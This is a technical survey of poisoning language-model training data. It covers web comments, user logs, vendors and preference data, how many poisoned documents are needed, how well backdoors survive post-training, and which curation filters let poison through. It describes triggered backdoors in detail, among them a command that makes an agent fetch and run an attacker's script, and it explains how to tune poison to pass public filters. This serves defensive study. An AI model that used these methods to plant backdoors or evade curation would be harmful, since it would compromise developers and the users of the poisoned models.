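When a developer retrains a model on data from its users, anyone with an account can contribute to the training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early example. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages. The damage was obvious because Tay posted in public. A developer that collects user data for months before retraining has more time to filter it, but may take longer to notice an attack.

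An attacker's options depend on the type of data. Feedback ratings can become preference data, so an attacker can give high ratings to answers that, for example, recommend a certain product, but can't write the answers themselves. In a chat, the attacker writes the user's messages and can include a trigger, then keep asking until the model gives the desired reply.

Attackers who don't have an account can still get content into training data through coding-agent logs. These logs may record the files an agent read and the commands it ran. If an honest user asks the agent to work with a public code library, text that an attacker put in the library can end up in the log.

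An account may be free, but each one supplies only a small part of the data, so an attacker may need many. The attacker also can't tell which logs the developer will use. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have shown poisoned data can affect reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the researchers designed those attacks themselves, so the experiments don't show how often real users try to poison training data.

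A developer can make the attack more expensive by limiting how much each account contributes. It can also wait before using new logs, so staff have time to find and close fraudulent accounts.

### Controls at the point of collection

| Control | Route it closes | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes recorded at listing time | Split-view poisoning | Content that was already bad when the publisher listed it |
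| Snapshots at random times | Most frontrunning | Edits that nobody reverts quickly |
| Delayed ingestion | Most frontrunning; user accounts that staff close in time | Edits and accounts that nobody flags |
| Quarantine and testing | Uploaded datasets with detectable malicious content | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Source allowlists | Unknown propaganda sites and crawler traps | Comments and expired domains on approved sites |

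Hashes are useful only if the attacker can't replace the hash list, which is why some publishers sign the list. Quarantine means keeping outside data on an isolated system until it passes automated tests. NCSC New Zealand recommends scanning it there for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. If the team then trains on the copy it tested, a later malicious update from the uploader won't affect the model.

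An allowlist admits only approved sources, while a blocklist excludes known bad ones. The TildeOpen developers used a blocklist to remove sites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. The French government agency VIGINUM had exposed the network in February 2024, when Common Crawl held at most a few dozen articles from its English site, so a developer who kept a blocklist up to date had time to block it.

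Blocklists miss propaganda on sites they don't include. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained reviewers checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported these narratives, because many were on mainstream sites. The documents came from search engines, so the proportions may differ in a training crawl.

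Carlini and colleagues also suggest trusting a claim in web data only if it appears on many different sites. That would stop someone who controls a single domain, but the Pravda network had more than 190 websites when VIGINUM exposed it.

Strict source rules also remove a larger share of the data in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, and well over half of those pages come from outlets under government editorial control. A developer who excluded the government-controlled outlets would lose about a tenth of the Uyghur data.

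## How much poisoned data is needed and what later training removes

An attacker has to get enough poisoned text into a training set for the attack to work. Researchers have measured that amount as a share of all training text (the poison rate) and as a number of documents (the poison count), and the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about large models. A larger training set is harder to poison if the attack needs a fixed rate, such as 0.1 percent, but easier if it needs only a fixed count, because the attacker has more places to put the same number of documents.

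Poisoning 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take up to 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. A fixed count of 250 such documents is only 420,000 tokens, however large the training set is. A developer who assumes an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data can limit the threat model to governments and large spam operations, but if a fixed count is enough, the threat model has to include anyone with a few hundred web pages.

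### The rate-based view

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive clean post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

Three of the four attacks still worked after later training. One trigger made the model produce gibberish, and another made it repeat its own prompt, which could leak confidential instructions. The third attack had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or false facts. The fourth used a trigger meant to switch off refusals, which still garbled the model's answers but didn't make them measurably less safe.

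The gibberish attack also worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, or 1 million tokens. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the rate or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each run three times. They also did extra runs with half or double the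 clean data for the two smaller sizes, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size, while the attack failed with 100. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

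One plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo the behavior that follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarized the results with a fitted formula, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples:

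success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80 percent success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, so in practice it hardly increases. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is unreliable for datasets far outside that range.

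Producing gibberish is also one of the simplest behaviours an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) fairly points out that the result doesn't show 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

### What clean training did to these backdoors

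Souly and colleagues tested whether backdoors fade with further training. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spaced out the poisoned data. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took much more training than the last.

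Clean training also made testers less likely to find the backdoor by accident, which helps the attacker. Just after poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but this soon stopped during clean training.

Fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, also nearly eliminated the backdoor.

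However, the stand-in directly opposed the planted behaviour, and developers can do that only for behaviours they have thought of. One of these is complying with harmful requests, which may be why the refusal backdoor in the 2024 study failed. Ordinary post-training has no examples that teach a model not to run one particular command.

### A command that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor command that made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one memorized command gives lasting control. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that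 works by issuing terminal commands.

The team tested two triggers. One was file paths containing a certain company's name, which an employee might type without any help from the attacker. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The poison rate was 0.1 percent, or 100 million tokens. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

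| Model size | Ordinary text: at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary text: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 13.1% of prompts | 0.7% | 2.1% of prompts | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt figures are relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users, while the single-attempt figures measure the risk to one user on one occasion. Successes were unevenly spread. With the 1.7B model, 51.9 percent of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but about 97 percent would have if every prompt had had the same 10.9 percent chance per attempt. Differences between training runs explain some of this unevenness, as the 32-attempt figure for that model ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent across runs.

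The controls are convincing because models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of samples on matching prompts without the trigger. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

Testing the base model could also have been misleading. Before fine-tuning, the 4B models produced the command on an average of 30.2 percent of ordinary-text prompts, and one of them did so on only 1.3 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 92.0 percent, and it barely changed in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the chat format, so clean fine-tuning allowed the backdoor's behavior to appear.

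### Whether count or rate predicts success

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, with one run for each setting. At 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on the 4B model on only 1.4 percent of prompts in 32 attempts. The 2025 experiments reliably produced gibberish with slightly less poisoned text, 420,000 tokens. A command that must survive post-training seems to need much more poison than gibberish measured straight after pretraining.

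With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at every size tested. This is consistent with the earlier result, partly because the documents were much shorter. They were about 200 tokens each, or roughly 50,000 tokens in total, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. An analyst who puts "250 documents" into a threat model should also record their length and the behaviour the attack was meant to plant.

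The most direct comparison between the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data used 50,000 poisoned documents at each model size, with about 25 tokens of training data per parameter. The rare string worked on 0.6 percent of prompts at 0.6B parameters, 20.8 percent at 1.7B and 0.8 percent at 4B. Neither number nor share alone explains this pattern. The string should have worked equally well on all three models if only the number mattered, and less well on the larger models if only the share mattered, because their training sets diluted the poison more.

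Chance probably explains much of this. The three main runs at 1.7B used ten times as many poisoned tokens but reached at most 9.4 percent, compared with 20.8 percent here. The 1.7B model with fewer poisoned tokens also trained on a smaller amount of clean text, which may have helped the attack. Single runs can't separate these explanations.

Current evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples, rather than a fixed share of the data, is strong for simple triggered behaviour during pretraining and fine-tuning but weak for complex actions that have to survive post-training. A cautious developer should still plan for small counts, because wrongly assuming that an attacker needs 0.1 percent of the data would leave most potential attackers out of the threat model.

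### A theory of overall damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's general quality. They compare a poisoned model with a matched clean one and define the damage Δ as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. In their experiments it followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* were fitted to the data and varied with model size and training time. If training responded smoothly to poison, *a* would be 2, because a little poison would move the weights by an amount proportional to *ε*, and near the best setting of the weights the error grows with the square of the distance. Doubling the poison would then quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so training could not have responded smoothly.

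Some rare examples carry a lot of information. In the proposed explanation, the learner caps the influence of extreme examples. A higher cap keeps more of the useful information from rare examples but also gives the poison more influence, so the best cap depends on the poison rate. Halder and colleagues solve this exactly for a simple regression model, in which a lower value of the parameter *q* means extreme examples are more common.

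How quickly the damage falls as the poison rate *ε* shrinks depends on how much data there is per parameter. When the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed, the damage scales as *ε*^(*q*/(*q*+2)). Each parameter then depends on only a few examples, and a single poisoned one can distort it badly. When data is plentiful, many clean examples per parameter dilute the poison, and the damage scales as *ε*^(2−2/*q*). For *q* = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

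The theory doesn't reconcile count with rate, because it leaves out whether a trigger works. It also assumes the poison is spread at random over the model's parameters, whereas a backdoor attacker aims every document at one rare string. The formula implies that, other things being equal, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the training set grows. A backdoor could still keep working in that case, since Hu and colleagues found almost no loss of general quality in models that ran the attacker's command. The link between the regression model and real language models is still a hypothesis.

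### Larger models and persistence

Hu and colleagues found that the planted command survived better in larger models, but planted opinions seem to survive less well in them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that the share of a planted brand preference that survived fine-tuning fell from about 40 percent in a model with 65 million parameters to under 15 percent in one with 1.3 billion.

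The trigger most likely explains the difference. Clean fine-tuning examples almost never contain it, so they do little to weaken the model's response to it. A brand preference has no trigger, so fine-tuning can weaken it by changing how the model answers ordinary questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger, and those survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

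The studies also measured different things. A model could show a preference just by rating one sentence as more likely than another, but it had to write out a complete command correctly to show the backdoor. Small models may have learned the association but been unable to write the command, in which case some of the rise with model size reflects general ability.

The studies also differed in how much training the models received relative to their size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Their trend with size could partly reflect this difference. The brand-preference models all had about 40 tokens per parameter. At the same poison rate, the larger ones saw more poisoned text but kept less of its effect. Planting a preference and a command in the same set of models would be a much better test than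 comparing the two studies.

Experiments that start from already trained models don't settle the question either. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster, but that larger Gemma-2 models probably did so more slowly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning almost completely erased simple backdoors from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning mostly left what remained of the backdoor in place.

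### From 13 billion parameters to the frontier

None of the pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Applying the fixed-count result to a large training set is a big extrapolation, but not an absurd one. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are about 23 times the 260 billion that the 13B model was trained on, and the experiments already covered a range of about 22 times. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat across that range, a steep rise over the next 23-fold increase would be surprising.

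Persistence is harder to extrapolate. Large developers do far more post-training than any of these studies did. Hu and colleagues also left out the phase on carefully chosen data that the K2 and Olmo 3 teams ran after pretraining, and say its effect on poison is unknown. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B model, but their evidence is weak because they tested only three model sizes and one kind of command.

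Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and test at the end which ones still work. A developer would then learn how its own post-training affects poison in models of the size it releases.

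## What filtering, deduplication and rewriting let through

Text that an attacker plants on the web can affect a model only if it gets through curation, which discards most of what a crawler collects. The chance that a planted item reaches the final training set is its inclusion probability. If this probability is low, the attacker has to plant more, so it largely determines how much effort an attack takes.

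### What each step removes

Developers curate data to make models more accurate, and they judge each step by whether it does. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, a guide from NVIDIA, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained models on the same data at three stages of curation. Average scores on standard tests were 57.2 percent with raw text, 58.9 percent after deduplication and 59.5 percent after quality filtering as well. A filter can raise these scores without removing any well-written lies.

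| Step | What it removes by design | Why planted text can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text extraction | Menus, page code, other clutter | A comment or article is ordinary page text |
| Heuristic rules | Very short or repetitive pages, pages full of symbols, blocked web addresses | The rules mostly count words and characters |
| Language identification | Pages in unwanted languages | The attacker writes in the wanted language |
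| Quality classifier | Pages that score low for style or educational value | The attacker can imitate a good style |
| Deduplication | Repeated documents | The same comment on two different pages gives two different documents |
| Synthetic rewriting | Clumsy wording, stray characters | A faithful paraphrase keeps a false claim |

Only the list of blocked addresses comes close to a check for malice.

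### Comments planted across the web

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, estimates the inclusion probability of comments posted on other people's websites. Its method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to what got through the previous step. The first is 3.4 percent, the share of crawled pages with comments in a sample of 181,857. To avoid posting on live sites, the researchers replaced real comments in the archived pages with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of these pairs.

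The researchers then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining dataset. Heuristic rules kept 28.8 percent of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of the remainder. Together that is 5.5 percent. Deduplication made no difference. The result is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

To get *n* poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker has to poison a number of pages equal to *n* divided by this probability. In earlier experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and getting that many into the training set would take about 190,000 pages.

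This figure is too high in one respect, because it assumes the attacker picks pages at random, and 96.6 percent of those pages have no comments. An attacker who looks for comment sections first would need only about 6,300 successful posts. But posting may be harder than the estimate assumes. In a larger count of pages with comments, only 23 percent let people post without an account, and the researchers didn't test whether live sites would block automated posts or delete them later.

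The figure is also too low because comments are much shorter than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments. Those documents had about 1,680 tokens each, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. Matching the total amount of text would take about 8,400 included comments, and therefore more than 200,000 successful posts. Longer comments would reduce that number but might attract more attention from moderators.

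The same method showed that online advertising doesn't work for this kind of attack. Advertisers can also put their own words on other people's pages, but the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills in later. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most slots filled with frames whose contents the page can't access. A few contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

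Developers could remove comments during extraction, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat newly added user text as riskier. Removing comments would be simple but would also remove a lot of genuine discussion.

### What remains after rewriting and training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test this step, the researchers planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. False claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents. Garbled text survived in 1.2 percent, and word-for-word repetition of a prompt in 1.0 percent.

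Rewriting also separated a trigger from the behavior it was meant to activate. In examples designed to switch off refusals, the harmful content survived 70.0 percent of the time but the trigger string only 6.7 percent. Rewriting could therefore be a good defense against backdoors with odd triggers, as long as the developer doesn't also train on the original pages, but it is a poor defense against propaganda.

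For that reason the researchers used brand preferences in their training experiment. They wrote short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the pretraining data. The table shows how often the largest model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's chosen brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

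| 1.3-billion-parameter model | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the shift. The poison in these runs looked like a chat transcript, with a label before each speaker's turn, a format that a filter could easily spot. When the researchers left the labels out, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning, even at the highest poison rate.

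The attack looks less practical when the two halves of the study are combined. For the largest model, 0.001 percent of the training data is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. Getting that many through curation would take about 250,000 successful posts, and would produce a shift of about two percentage points after fine-tuning. The study shows convincingly that comments can reach training data, but gives little reason to expect them to change a finished model's opinions.

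### Filters respond to style

Ordinary filters do catch some poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data. They used an optimization method to find other texts that would push the model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response. These texts were strings of barely connected words, and a quality classifier from NVIDIA's NeMo Curator toolkit marked every one as low quality. The researchers hadn't tried to make the texts look natural, and they don't report how much ordinary text the classifier would also reject.

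Fluent text is much harder to catch. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) compares ways for data owners to mark their text so that they can later tell whether a model trained on it. Random strings and repeated templates stood out from normal training data. Invented facts in ordinary prose had word frequencies similar to those of normal data and were about as predictable to a language model, so removing them would also have discarded much of the real data.

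Zhang and colleagues studied tools that feed bad content to crawlers and ran the tools' output through reconstructions of public curation pipelines. The StarCoder2 pipeline let through 93.6 percent of the deliberately faulty code from Poison Fountain and 95.0 percent of unfiltered code from GitHub. Curation barely changed the share of code with defects, which was 65.2 percent afterwards. The code would reach a dataset like StarCoder2's only if someone also uploaded it to public repositories.

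The results for text varied widely between pipelines.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM kept only 0.1 percent of the poisoned text, but it also kept only 0.2 percent of genuine documentation, so the low figure is little evidence of success. Most of the poisoned text failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks, and none of the pipelines removed it for being wrong.

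The reconstructions seem realistic. The FineWeb reconstruction kept 3.0 percent of the Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had archived. The two crawls the researchers searched contained 36 of these pages, so at that rate about one should have reached the real FineWeb dataset, and the researchers found one there.

Quality classifiers have the same weakness. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score for educational value enough to get it into the training data. For *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French models, researchers hid 35 documents of benchmark material among 99,965 web pages. The classifiers that usually lead to better models also ranked these documents higher, even though the documents weren't designed to fool a classifier. A developer therefore can't assume that a classifier that is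 better for training is also safer.

### Testing poison against public filters

Many of these filters are public, so attackers can test their text before publishing it. How much this helps depends on how much of the document they control. In the HALFLIFE study, GPT-4.1 wrote comments and revised them over several rounds based on whether they survived the pipeline, but survival didn't improve significantly. The page containing one comment, which claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, still scored almost 300 times the quality threshold.

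Rewording probably made little difference because the filters evaluate the whole page, of which a comment is only a small part. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, close to the 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments. Choosing better pages would probably help the attacker more. They could run the filters on existing pages and comment only on those that pass, which would avoid most of the filtering losses. A developer that publishes its filters should therefore assume an inclusion probability higher than 0.13 percent.

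An attacker who writes the whole document can gain much more. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one crawler trap and changed its page format one feature at a time. When each paragraph ended with a period, 91.9 percent of the trap's pages passed the FineWeb pipeline, compared with 16.4 percent without the periods. DCLM's classifier rejected both versions.

Poisoned fine-tuning data can also pass quality filters. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that quality selection removed most openly harmful examples. They then tuned harmful examples to score well on a public quality model. More than 90 percent of these stayed in the dataset even when selection discarded 90 percent of all the data, and they also survived well under two other quality models. Stricter selection increased the poisoned share of the dataset because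 it removed clean examples faster than poisoned ones.

### Curation as a target

An attacker can also interfere with curation. Developers often use classifiers and blocklists that other people made, and someone who could edit them could change which of millions of pages end up in the training data. A tampered classifier could give high scores to pages with a certain phrase, and a tampered blocklist could exclude a reliable news site. The exclusion would be hard to notice because there would be no bad document to find. Both attacks are inferred from how pipelines work, not demonstrated in experiments. A team can guard against them by storing a hash of every classifier and blocklist, and by checking how many pages from each major site a new version removes.

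*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes experiments in which an attacker uses deduplication to remove a chosen image from a dataset by adding near-duplicates of it. If the software deletes every copy of a duplicated item, one near-duplicate is enough. If it keeps one copy, the attacker can add several images that each resemble the target but not one another, so that the target is likely to be the one removed. The aim was to find out whether the target had been in the dataset, but the same method could remove good data.

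Other papers study attacks on the software that detects duplicates. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) shows that small changes to an image can give it the same perceptual hash as a different one. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024) finds, mainly through theory, that attackers can defeat a standard method of finding similar items if its settings are poorly chosen. Neither paper tests a text-training pipeline, so the threat to language models is plausible but unproven.

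Which duplicate is kept also matters. Parmar and colleagues' models scored an average of 60.5 percent when they kept documents from older sources and 58.9 percent when they kept newer ones. They were measuring accuracy, but keeping the older version should also help against an attacker who republishes a good article with a few false sentences, because the original would usually be older.

Curation software also has to open files from strangers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23307* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a bug in NeMo Curator, the toolkit whose classifier caught the Winter Soldier texts. A malicious file could make versions before 25.07 run an attacker's code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23307* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10 and lists data tampering as a possible result. Neither entry shows that anyone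 exploited the flaw, but an intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face did involve dataset processing. The system a team uses to quarantine outside data should therefore have no access to the finished training set.

### Detectors built to find poison

General screening tools are bad at detecting carefully designed poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested such tools on crowdsourced data, and most found no poisoned examples. Researchers have therefore begun to build detectors specifically for poisoned data, mainly for images.

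Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, trained simple classifiers to recognize altered images using embeddings from an existing model, ImageBind. The best classifier made no mistakes on held-out images from a set of 500 normal and 500 altered ones. It did worse on alterations made with the Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that will fool a classifier. The altered images were designed to fool a finished model, and the researchers didn't test whether training on them would poison a model. They also didn't test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

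In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach for datasets that pair images with text. They reasoned that because a small set of poisoned examples has to push the model in one direction, it should leave patterns across the dataset even if each example looks normal. For instance, several unrelated images might be paired with the same unusual phrase. TraceGuard ranks examples by combinations of six such patterns and looks for examples near the top of several rankings. It doesn't require knowledge of the attack or the poison rate.

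Across 19 attack setups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9 percent of the poisoned examples and 23.0 percent of the clean ones. In 13 setups, the attack success measure was 1 percent or less after training on the data TraceGuard had filtered. But one attack still worked 94.0 percent of the time, even though TraceGuard found 91.3 percent of its poisoned examples.

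TraceGuard also did much worse against attackers who knew how it worked. By varying the images and wording, they reduced its detection rate for one attack to 1 percent, but this also cut the attack's success rate without any defense from 87.4 to 8.1 percent. For another attack, just using two alternative phrasings reduced detection to 12.7 percent and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6 to 16.5 percent.

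The biggest obstacle to using TraceGuard on web-scale data is how rare the poison would be. For one attack, it missed the poisoned examples at all four poison rates tested below 5 percent, while Carlini and colleagues needed to poison only 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M. It also removed 5 to 20 percent of the examples in clean datasets. Even if it kept its average performance on LAION-400M, it would discard about 21.6 million clean images to catch 984 of the 1,000 poisoned ones.

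## Annotation, data and reinforcement learning environment vendors

Purchased data gets into a model more easily than scraped text because developers filter it less, having requested and paid for it. It usually enters during post-training, when little further training remains to weaken its effects. Buying data also gives vendors information, because the instructions they receive reveal what the developer wants its next model to do.

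### What labs buy and who handles it

The simplest product that developers buy from these vendors is a label, such as "abusive" on a comment. They also buy preference comparisons, example answers written by experts and, most recently, reinforcement learning environments.

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to do this work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), puts its network at more than five million people. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

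A developer may deal only with the vendor, while the vendor passes some of the work to a subcontractor that hires the workers.

| Party | What they can alter | What they can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker | Their own labels, choices and answers | The items they receive and the instructions for them |
| Subcontractor | Anything its workers hand in, and who gets which item | Instructions for whole batches, workers' records |
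| Data vendor | Every delivery, including the results of quality checks | Several customers' instructions and projects, workers' identities |
| Environment vendor | Tasks, tools and graders | The skills a customer wants to train, and the model's attempts if the vendor hosts the environment |

Workers have the least access, but there are too many of them for a developer to know individually. Some may also submit a chatbot's answer as their own, and the developer then unknowingly buys another model's output.

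### How flipped comparisons reach the model

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual way to train one assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Suppose A is accurate, B is misleading, and honest raters prefer A in 90 percent of comparisons like this one. A's score then ends up higher than B's by about ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

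The same number of flipped comparisons can barely affect a reward model or reverse its preference on a topic, depending on whether honest raters also judged prompts on that topic. Suppose one rater supplies 2 percent of these comparisons and reverses every honest judgment. Accurate answers then win 88.4 percent of the time instead of 90, and the learned reward difference falls only from 2.2 to about 2.0. But if the rater reverses judgments only on prompts that mention an obscure product, and no one else has rated such prompts, accurate answers win 10 percent of those comparisons. The reward model can then learn a difference of 2.2 in favour of misleading answers about that product.

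The language model still has to learn the flipped preference during reinforcement learning, and it has little chance to do so if no prompt in that stage mentions the product. Direct preference optimization avoids this limitation because it trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

Early experiments fit this account. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr simulated a rater who added a secret word to prompts and marked the harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons made the reward model much less accurate when the word was present, but it took about 5 percent for the backdoor to carry over to the finished language model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues needed to poison only 0.5 percent of the data with direct preference optimization, compared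 with at least 4 percent with a reward model.

In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 5 percent is 5,000, which one rater working at one a minute could finish in about two weeks. The same rater could finish 0.5 percent in about a day. Both papers express the requirement as a share of the data, but later work on pretraining and supervised fine-tuning found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. If preference training behaves the same way, a bigger dataset would offer less protection than it would if the share mattered most.

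### Contributions that make a model leak

A contributor can also use poisoned data to steal what other contributors wrote. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a September 2026 study from Northeastern University, tested this on models fine-tuned with questions and answers from many people.

The attacker submits an ordinary question with its answer, plus an extra exchange in which a user asks for a question on a topic such as matrices and the reply is the submitted question. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including those other people contributed. Once the developer deploys the model, the attacker asks it many times for questions on each of about 400 topics, and concentrates on topics where the replies look least like something any model would make up.

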